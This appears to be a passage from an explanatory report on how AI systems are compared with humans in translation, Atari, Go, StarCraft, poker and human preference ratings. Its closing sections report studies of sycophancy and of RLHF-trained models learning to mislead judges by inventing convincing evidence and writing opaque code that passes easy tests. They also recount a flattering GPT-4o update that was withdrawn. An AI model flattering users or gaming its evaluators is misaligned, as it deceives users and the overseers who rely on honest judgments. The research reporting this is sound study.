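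Systems later began to outrank human translations under MQM too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines WMT's MQM scores from 2022 to 2024. A human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Depending on the pair, 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments contained at least one error.

The 2024 result looks different in WMT's main evaluation, which used Error Span Annotation (ESA). ESA judges also mark errors as major or minor, but then score each segment from 0 to 100 themselves. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations reached the top cluster in seven of 11 language pairs. German and Spanish were among the seven, although the German references came sixth and ninth under MQM and the Spanish one came eighth.

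Part of the explanation is that a cluster can contain many systems that the judges could not reliably tell apart. The best systems' Spanish was nearly flawless, so a translation could plausibly rank eighth and still be in the top cluster. "In the top cluster" therefore has the same weakness as Microsoft's definition of parity, except that here it makes the human translators look better than they may be.

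### Where systems win

Machine translation systems had become so good by 2025 that the WMT organizers subtitled their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a model to predict which news articles, social media threads and video transcripts would be hardest to translate, and kept those for the test set.

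Professional agencies translated the texts, and different sponsors paid for different languages. The table compares their translations with those of the highest-scoring system for each language pair. Most scores run from 0 to 100. The last two rows show MQM penalties, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Human | Best system | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Crowd workers |
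| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Crowd workers |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Crowd workers |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, researchers and students |
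| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Crowd workers |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Crowd workers |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Crowd workers |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| Japanese–Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
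| English–Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |

The system won in the first nine pairs, the human translation won in the next five, and Korean was a statistical tie. The Maasai win means little, because both translations were largely unusable. In the other eight pairs, the judges considered the best systems' translations of everyday material better than the agencies'.

Comparing one human translation with the best of about 18 systems favors the systems, since one may come first by luck. But luck is not the main explanation, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone matched or beat the human translation in ten of the 15 language pairs. Newer models may well win in more languages.

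The choice of judges may matter more. The human translation finished in the top cluster in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by crowd workers or university staff and students. Although the crowd workers were bilingual and had good records on the platform, the pattern resembles what Toral and colleagues found in 2018. This doesn't prove that the judges caused the difference, because each group judged different languages. Icelandic and Estonian, for instance, have far less text for a system to learn from than Russian or German.

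English–Chinese is the most convincing win for machine translation in 2025, because ten systems scored above the human translation and the judges were experienced professionals. The 2024 MQM results add some support for English–German and English–Spanish, where the best systems also outscored the human references.

The largest margin was in Russian, probably in part because the human translation was weak. When the organizers had two language models rate the human translations, the Russian one scored lowest of the 13 they checked. These ratings are fallible, since the Icelandic translation scored almost as badly and human judges ranked it first. But agencies do sometimes deliver poor work. In 2024, the organizers showed low automatic scores to the agencies that had supplied the Russian and Hindi translations. The Russian agency improved its work, while the Hindi agency said its translations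 were flawless. The judges later placed the Hindi translations in the third cluster.

The systems won by 13 points, but they were not expert translators of Russian either. In a separate set of difficult sentences, modelled on exercises for university translation students, even the top systems carried over English word order and translated set phrases too rigidly. The researchers compared the mistakes to those of beginners.

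When translating into Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the dialect. GPT-4.1 came within two points of the human translation, but Gemini scored 60.6 and several systems scored below 5.

### What the judges missed

A researcher with experience in human translation rechecked part of the Serbian evaluation and found that it had missed words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as errors. She rescored nine translations of 40 documents. Gemini still came first, but narrowly, with 87.4 against 86.9 for the human translation. In the full official evaluation, it had led by more than five points, and four other systems had also scored above the human translation.

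The official method only subtracts points for errors, so a correct but wooden sentence scores the same as an elegant one. She also marked passages that were especially idiomatic. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and under 1% in GPT-4.1's.

Judges may overlook most of the errors as well. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors in translations that WMT annotators had already checked. The professionals found 90% of the errors the annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found. The ranking may still hold if the annotators overlook errors equally often in human and machine translations, but it would change if the subtle errors they miss are more common in one.

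Some annotators in 2025 worked very fast. The two who judged English–Ukrainian averaged 23 seconds per segment, or about 0.3 seconds per English word. That is a normal speed for reading the English alone, but they also had to read the translation, mark its errors and choose a score.

### Fiction

Systems got their highest scores of 2025 on literary texts, up to 98.8 out of 100 in Bhojpuri. The English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction website. The organizers had too few stories to select difficult ones. They warn that counting errors may reward a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. They also point out that WMT's human translations don't go through the editing that a published literary translation would.

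Zhang, Zhao and Eger tested this more directly in 2024 in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, comparing machine translations with published human ones. When students used MQM, they rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine's. Judges who picked the best and worst of several translations chose the human one as best at least 80% of the time, and more expert judges did better than students. Published translators consistently beat the language models, whose versions were more literal and less varied.

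The WMT scores show that judges find few errors in machine translations of accessible fiction, not that systems have overtaken literary translators. Such translations are useful to someone who wants to follow the plot of a story that nobody has translated.

### Translators who start from machine output

WMT has since moved away from comparing a system with a person working alone. For 2026, it supplied references made up of machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind*, a 2026 paper on building such references automatically, reports that one such set competed as a system in an evaluation with 48 entrants and more than 102,000 human annotations.

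*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank human and machine translations in 21 language pairs. Post-edited translations had the best average rank, 1.3, and came first or second in every pair that included them. Translations that people made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machine translation systems.

In Microsoft's 2018 test, by contrast, correcting Google Translate's output produced a slightly worse translation than starting from scratch. Machine drafts are now much better, so it makes sense that a professional would gain from using one. But the 2026 ranking comes from an automatic judge, which may score post-edited translations higher because they tend to stay closer to the source than translations written from scratch.

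## What do victories over human players show?

Evaluations of translation systems often changed with the judges. Games avoid this problem because the rules determine the score. But whether a program wins still depends on whom it plays and under what conditions. On Atari games, the same kind of program has looked superhuman when compared with one human baseline and barely competent when compared with another.

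### A tester with two hours of practice

In 2015, DeepMind announced that a program called DQN had reached "human-level" play across a set of 49 Atari games. DQN learned each game from only the screen image and the score. DeepMind compared it with one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played without sound because DQN received no sound either.

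Atari scores run from single digits to millions, so researchers convert them to a common scale. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for what is now called the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = 100% × (program's score − random play's score) / (tester's score − random play's score)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scores about 1.5 points and the tester averaged 30.5. A program that scores 400, roughly DQN's score, gets (400 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5), or about 1,374%.

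DeepMind counted any score above 75% of the human tester's as human-level, and DQN reached that in 29 games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that after hundreds of hours of play, DQN outscored the tester in only 47% of games.

The tester played some games badly, so percentages in the thousands are sometimes due as much to the tester's weak play as to the program's skill. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the score is the margin of victory or defeat. Random play loses by 18.6 points on average, and the tester lost by 16.4. A program therefore scores 100% if it loses by 16.4, and each further point adds about 45 percentage points.

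### World records as the yardstick

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared programs with the world record for each game instead of the tester's score. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks them. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. In Breakout the record is 864, so a program that scores 400 gets 1,374% against the tester but 46% against the record.

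The researchers then tested Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN. The original Rainbow had a median score of about 200% against the tester. Rainbow-IQN's median score against the records was 3.13%, and it beat the record in four games.

The researchers also changed the conditions of play. Atari games are fully predictable, so a program can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To prevent this, the team made the console repeat the program's previous action a quarter of the time. They also removed the usual time limit, because people had set many of the records over several hours. Rainbow-IQN beat no records with five minutes per game, one with 30 minutes and four with no limit. It was still playing and scoring after 100 hours in three of those four games (Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids). Being able to play for that long is a real advantage,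 but it doesn't show that the program plays better than a person in any given minute.

World records are a harsh standard for a program's typical play, because a record is the best game anyone has reported, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged the program's scores over 100 games. A professional player's average would also fall short of the record. The records are the right comparison for a claim of superhuman play, but a score of 3% doesn't mean an ordinary person would play better.

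### Beating the tester everywhere

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program of its kind to outscore the human tester in all 57 games of an expanded Atari test. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) concentrated on the games where earlier programs had failed. One of these programs, MuZero, had a higher average than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%), but it lost to the tester in six games and did no better than random play in one of them, Venture. To keep very high scores from hiding such failures, Badia and colleagues also reported an average in which no game could count for more than 100% or less than zero. Agent57 scored 100% on this measure and MuZero 89.9%.

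Agent57 passed the tester in 51 games within five billion frames, but it needed 78 billion in Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed far less experience, though a 200th of 78 billion frames is still about 75 days of play.

Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do. The table compares Agent57's results with the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected. In the last two columns, random play counts as 0%.

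| Game | Tester | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 against tester | Agent57 against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotank | 11.9 | 127.3 | 76 | 1,290% | 170% |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,203 | −3,272 | 101% | 93% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 790 | 864 | 2,739% | 91% |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 18,756 | 114,000 | 284% | 17% |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 992,341 | 89,218,328 | 5,617% | 1.1% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |

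Agent57 beat the tester by the smallest margin in Skiing, but this was one of its better results against the records, because the tester skied nearly as well as the game allows. In Video Pinball, the comparison with the record is misleading. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the Atari software subtracts a million points whenever the score reaches a million, so a program can't show a score anywhere near the record.

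*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that programs were still far from superhuman and that researchers should use human world records as their standard. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a program, LBC, that beat 24 world records. The rules were easier than those Toromanoff and colleagues had used, because the console never repeated an action unexpectedly. But LBC had only half an hour per game, which makes records in long games harder to beat.

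LBC's average against the tester was 10,078%, about twice Agent57's. One game, James Bond, accounts for about 40% of that average. LBC beat the highest recorded human score in some games, but in six others it scored below the tester, who had two hours' practice. Those six include Pitfall (3%) and Private Eye (22%). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts LBC's average at 76.67% of the human records and reports that no program had passed 80%.

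### Giving the program two hours as well

Some researchers have limited the program's practice to the tester's two hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave their program, EfficientZero, two hours of practice at each of 26 games. Its average score was 194.3% and its median 109.0%. Scores listed by Fan and colleagues put it ahead of the tester in 14 games. It scored 1,432% in Breakout but 8% in Alien and 0.1% in Private Eye. In *Simulus*, a 2025 study of the same two-hour test, the newest program beat the tester in 13 games.

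Even though both had two hours of practice, the human tester could draw on a lifetime of experience, while the program had to learn what objects on the screen were for. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari games rely on things people already know, such as that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, but collecting it lets the player fly for longer. Programs that learned only from the score did not discover this and soon ran out of fuel.

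### Competing with the person who recorded the games

DQN and Agent57 learned nothing from the human tester. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) directly compared a program, DQfD, with its demonstrator. One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and 12 times, for up to 20 minutes at a time. DQfD first learned to imitate recordings of this play and to estimate how many points each action would lead to. It then played the games itself and learned from both its own results and the recordings. DQfD had access to the score, whereas T-REX, which also outscored its Atari demonstrations, had to infer the aim of a game from ranked examples.

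DQfD's average score beat the person's worst recorded score in 29 of the 42 games and their best in 14. The 14 include Amidar, a marginal case in which DQfD averaged 2,325 and the person's best score was 2,341. A person's best score is a demanding target for an average, but Hester and colleagues took DQfD's average from the strongest stretch of its training, which helped DQfD.

The researchers trained two other programs for comparison, one that only imitated the person and one that learned only from its own play.

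| Game | Person's worst | Person's best | Imitation only | Own play only | DQfD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 17 | 79 | 3.5 | 275 | 308 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Hero | 35,155 | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |

The imitation-only program scored below the person's best in all 42 games. The chess models that played better than the games they trained on had learned from many players who made different mistakes, whereas this program learned from a few games by one person. It also often failed to predict what the person had done, even in the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information that the program doesn't receive.

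The program without demonstrations outscored the person's best score in 12 games, including 11 of the 14 where DQfD did. So DQfD probably didn't need the demonstrations to beat the person in most of those 14 games. Hero and James Bond are better examples of a learner building on its teacher. In Hero, DQfD beat the person's best score and scored almost five times as much as the program without demonstrations.

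Demonstrations also helped DQfD in some games where it still scored far less than the person. Points in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that a program that starts with random moves may never find them, but the recordings showed DQfD where some of them were.

Whether a program counts as "human-level" also depends heavily on which human it is compared with. This demonstrator's worst game of Montezuma's Revenge scored 32,300, nearly seven times the tester's average and more than three times Agent57's winning score. The demonstrator had longer to play than the tester, but a program could beat the tester at this game and still score far below the demonstrator.

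### What AlphaGo learned from people

Hester and colleagues describe how AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human experts from a set of 30 million. The moves came from the KGS Go Server, a website where the strongest players are mostly very good amateurs. The resulting network predicted the human move 57% of the time.

DeepMind made three major additions to this network to build the program that defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals in the world, in March 2016.

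- **Self-play.** A copy of the imitation network played games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original.
- **A value network.** DeepMind used the improved network to generate 30 million new games. From one position in each, a second network learned to predict who would win.
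- **Search.** Before each move, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations. The imitation network suggested moves worth considering, and the value network and quick simulated games estimated where they led. AlphaGo then played the move it had explored most.

In DeepMind's tests of an earlier version of AlphaGo, the imitation network alone had a rating of about 1,500, and the full program on a single machine had a rating of about 2,900. With a gap that large, the weaker side should win fewer than one game in 2,000. Imitation helped AlphaGo pick out plausible moves, but the further training and the search made it strong enough to match professionals.

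Search also allowed AlphaGo to play moves that the human players it learned from would not have chosen. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised professional commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, so a program that always chose the most likely human move would not have played it.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, with a million dollars at stake. Five games are a small sample, and a player has a 19% chance of winning at least four of them against an equally strong opponent. But a later version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, then beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0. Those results leave little doubt that it was stronger than any human under normal match conditions, although people later found odd strategies that defeat other superhuman Go programs.

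AlphaGo had also practised more than any person could. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* estimates that it played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee has played perhaps 50,000 in his life. This difference matters for claims about how efficiently machines learn, but not for claims about who plays better.

### Learning Go without human games

In 2017, DeepMind removed the human games from training. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. In each position it used search to find a better move than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network to choose that move and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

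After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. This result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. A second experiment comes closer, because the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts and compared it with the one that learned from self-play. The imitator started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

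Human games gave a Go program a head start, but a program could reach superhuman play with or without them. AlphaGo Master, the version that won the 60 online games, started from human data and then trained by self-play. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training.

Search remained important even for this version. Its network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead and 5,185 with search.

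Self-play worked so well partly because the rules of Go determine who won a finished game. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from millions of correctly scored games without human judgment. No comparable rules exist for scoring a model's summaries, and a reward model is a much less dependable substitute.

### AlphaStar and the speed of a mouse

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden from them. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. DeepMind then trained it further on winning games by players rated above 6,200.

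The imitation-only version reached a rating of about 3,700, higher than 84% of ranked players. That is impressive for a program that had never been rewarded for winning, but it is close to the bottom of the range of players it had learned from. The final version, after 44 days of training against other AlphaStar agents, rated higher than 99.8% of ranked players. Its rating was between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three.

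Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended on human games throughout training. DeepMind found that agents trained without them were much weaker. Random play in StarCraft almost never leads to a sensible strategy, so the human games helped the agents find strategies worth trying. A penalty for straying too far from human play kept the agents from forgetting those strategies.

Fairness is harder to judge in StarCraft than in Go, because StarCraft rewards physical speed as well as good decisions. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that early versions of AlphaStar had beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. TLO was not playing his usual race. The players objected mainly to what AlphaStar could see and how fast it could act.

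A human player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. The AlphaStar versions that won 10–0 could see every visible part of the map at once, so they could manage fights in several places without moving a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. That version had trained for only a week, so its loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

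DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390. But these are averages over whole games, and AlphaStar sometimes exceeded 1,000 actions a minute in battle, when speed matters most. Professionals reach high counts too, but many of their actions are repeated clicks that change nothing, while each of AlphaStar's could be exactly on target.

DeepMind required the version that reached Grandmaster to view the map through a camera and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. TLO helped to set these limits and considered them fair. AlphaStar played on the official online service against opponents who did not know they were facing it. This is much stronger evidence than the 10–0 result, but it does not fully settle the dispute, because a program that never misclicks gets more out of 22 actions than a person does, and no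 action limit would obviously make the two equal.

Even without that advantage, the result would not show that AlphaStar is superhuman in the strict sense, because it ranked above 99.8% of players, which leaves one player in 500 above it.

### Poker players with money at stake

Poker involves luck, so a weaker player can win for days at a time. Players can also easily get careless when their chips are worth nothing. Two Carnegie Mellon University matches dealt with both problems.

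In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of one-on-one no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals who specialized in that form of the game. The professionals shared $200,000 according to how well each did, so every hand could affect their pay. To reduce the role of luck, the organizers used each deal twice. If Libratus held strong cards against one professional, another professional held the same strong cards against Libratus at a different table.

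Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game. The probability of doing so well by chance was about 0.0002. The program did not get tired, while the players had a tiring schedule of around 1,500 hands each per day for 20 days. But the players could study its play and discuss it with each other in the evenings, which many tests of people against AI do not allow.

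Two years later, a program called Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon developed with Facebook, played the six-player version of the game. It played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. The professionals shared $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results, which gave them a reason to play well.

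Ten thousand hands are few for poker. Suppose the result of a hand typically varies by ten big blinds around its average. The standard error over 10,000 hands is then 10 / √10,000, or 0.1 big blinds per hand, which is large compared with the advantage that a strong player might have. The researchers therefore used a method called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. In simplified form:

corrected winnings = actual winnings − Σ (estimated value after each chance event − average estimated value over everything that could have happened)

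If Pluribus were dealt a pair of aces, for example, and the method's estimate of their value was five big blinds above an average hand, five big blinds would be subtracted from Pluribus's winnings. After a bad deal, the method would add to them. These adjustments average out to zero over many hands, so inaccurate estimates don't favour either side, although they remove less of the luck than accurate ones.

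After this correction, Pluribus's estimated win rate was 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was ahead. The range within two standard errors of the estimated win rate runs from just below zero to about 0.098, so the match was good evidence of an advantage but left its size uncertain. In a separate test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost.

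Both programs developed their strategies by playing against themselves, without learning from human games, so the professionals they played had not served as their demonstrators. The matches are strong evidence that the programs can beat skilled, motivated people at a particular form of poker, but they provide no evidence about whether a program can surpass the people it learns from.

### A superhuman claim from 2026

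*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what it means by "superhuman". Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. The program won 946 of 1,147 rated games on the public site (82.5%, ±2.2 percentage points). Against human players rated 100 or more, it won 69.6% of its games.

Beating mostly average players would not have justified the label, but the study also reports that the program came first in all ten weekly rankings during the test and was significantly ahead of each of the two highest-rated humans, counting every account they used. The study treats the ten rankings as a single record over time because they are not independent tests.

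The program lost about three in ten games to good players, but no human had a better record. Hidden information gives the weaker side a chance in any single game, as luck does in poker, so these losses don't rule out superhuman play.

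## What do judges reward when they prefer the machine?

Only the moves decide a game of Go, but people who compare two answers also notice length, layout and tone, which can decide the comparison even when neither answer is better. A model that learns from human preferences may pick up features that judges like for poor reasons, and similar judges may then reward those features in the final test.

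### Length

Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a quarter of their model's lead over Reddit posters to length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons OpenAI collected for WebGPT, users' votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences about chat.

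On the WebGPT data, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 and the average reward score by 0.82 points. To separate the two changes, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02 points, or about 2% of the total gain. That share was 27% for chat and 53% for technical answers. The 2% is a rough figure because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. In a gentler training run, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%.

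Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained in the usual way. For chat, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were AI models standing in for people, and they may have had their own bias towards length. But they didn't simply pick the longer answer. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, although these answers were longer than those of the length-trained model. Training for length evidently changed something besides length, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

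People's own preference for length seems much weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preference data as consistent but modest. Singhal and colleagues found that their data only slightly favoured longer answers, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Length is presumably easier for a reward model to learn than the other reasons behind people's choices. When the researchers balanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 53%. Another change to the training data halved the correlation with length without reducing accuracy.

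### Formatting and vocabulary

The largest recent measurements of formatting come from Compar:IA, a French government website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes on 116 models. Like Stiennon and colleagues with length, they used a regression to estimate how each feature of an answer related to winning, controlling for the other measured features and the model that wrote it.

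The table gives the estimates for a difference of one standard deviation. The last column converts them into win rates for two answers that would otherwise be evenly matched.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| More lists | +1.7% (could be chance) | 50.4% |

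Each effect is small, but they compound. An answer one standard deviation ahead in vocabulary, bold text and length would have about 1.40 times the odds of winning (1.168 × 1.110 × 1.083). Starting from even odds, that is a win rate of 58%, slightly higher than WebGPT's against its demonstrators.

These are associations, and some of them may reflect quality. A model that understands a question well may also organize its answer better, and a longer answer may be more complete. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking agreed no better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Its correlation with one broad index of them was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking, so the adjustment may have removed some real quality along with any bias.

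The advantage of bold text fell from 15.8% higher odds after one question to 3.1% after several. Users might pay less attention to formatting as they read more, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who vote immediately.

### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked any errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

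| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone and knew what they were testing for, so the error rates they found are approximate. Still, they found errors about 11 times as often as the crowdworkers did in confident answers, but less than twice as often in cautious ones.

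Confident answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Quality may explain some of that correlation, since a good answer can sound more confident. But factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

Asking judges about accuracy separately helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though its facts were no less accurate. Their bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged the details.

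### Agreement

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in the comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's views, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

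The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each, a model produced 4,096 replies that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Human judges, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Because each sycophantic reply was the best of thousands, the experiment tests how far persuasive writing can fool a judge. Ordinary sycophantic replies would probably succeed less often.

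Agreement is appropriate when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account in three sets of human preferences, from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena (a public website where users vote between anonymous models) and Community Alignment (which collects judgments from people in five countries). An AI grader rated how strongly each response agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

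| Source of preferences | All comparisons | User is right about a fact | User is wrong on a moral or interpersonal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement mostly when it was deserved. Chatbot Arena's users favoured it even more when the person was wrong on a moral or interpersonal question. Human judges' taste for flattery therefore varies, and may depend heavily on how researchers recruit and instruct them. Even a sensible preference for agreeing with correct claims can cause problems if the reward model learns to reward agreement in general.

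In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a preference test seemed to favour the new version, and OpenAI released it.

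### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, claimed that ordinary training with human feedback can make a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They used tasks with known solutions, so they could check what judges believed against the correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges recruited on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read one in full in that time. Judges earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,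 and they could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model based on human judgments of arguments in this task. They trained the programming model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

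Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' outputs, but judges approved of them more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
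| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, judges were less accurate than chance. The reading models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Judges put no less effort into evaluating the trained models' outputs. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often.

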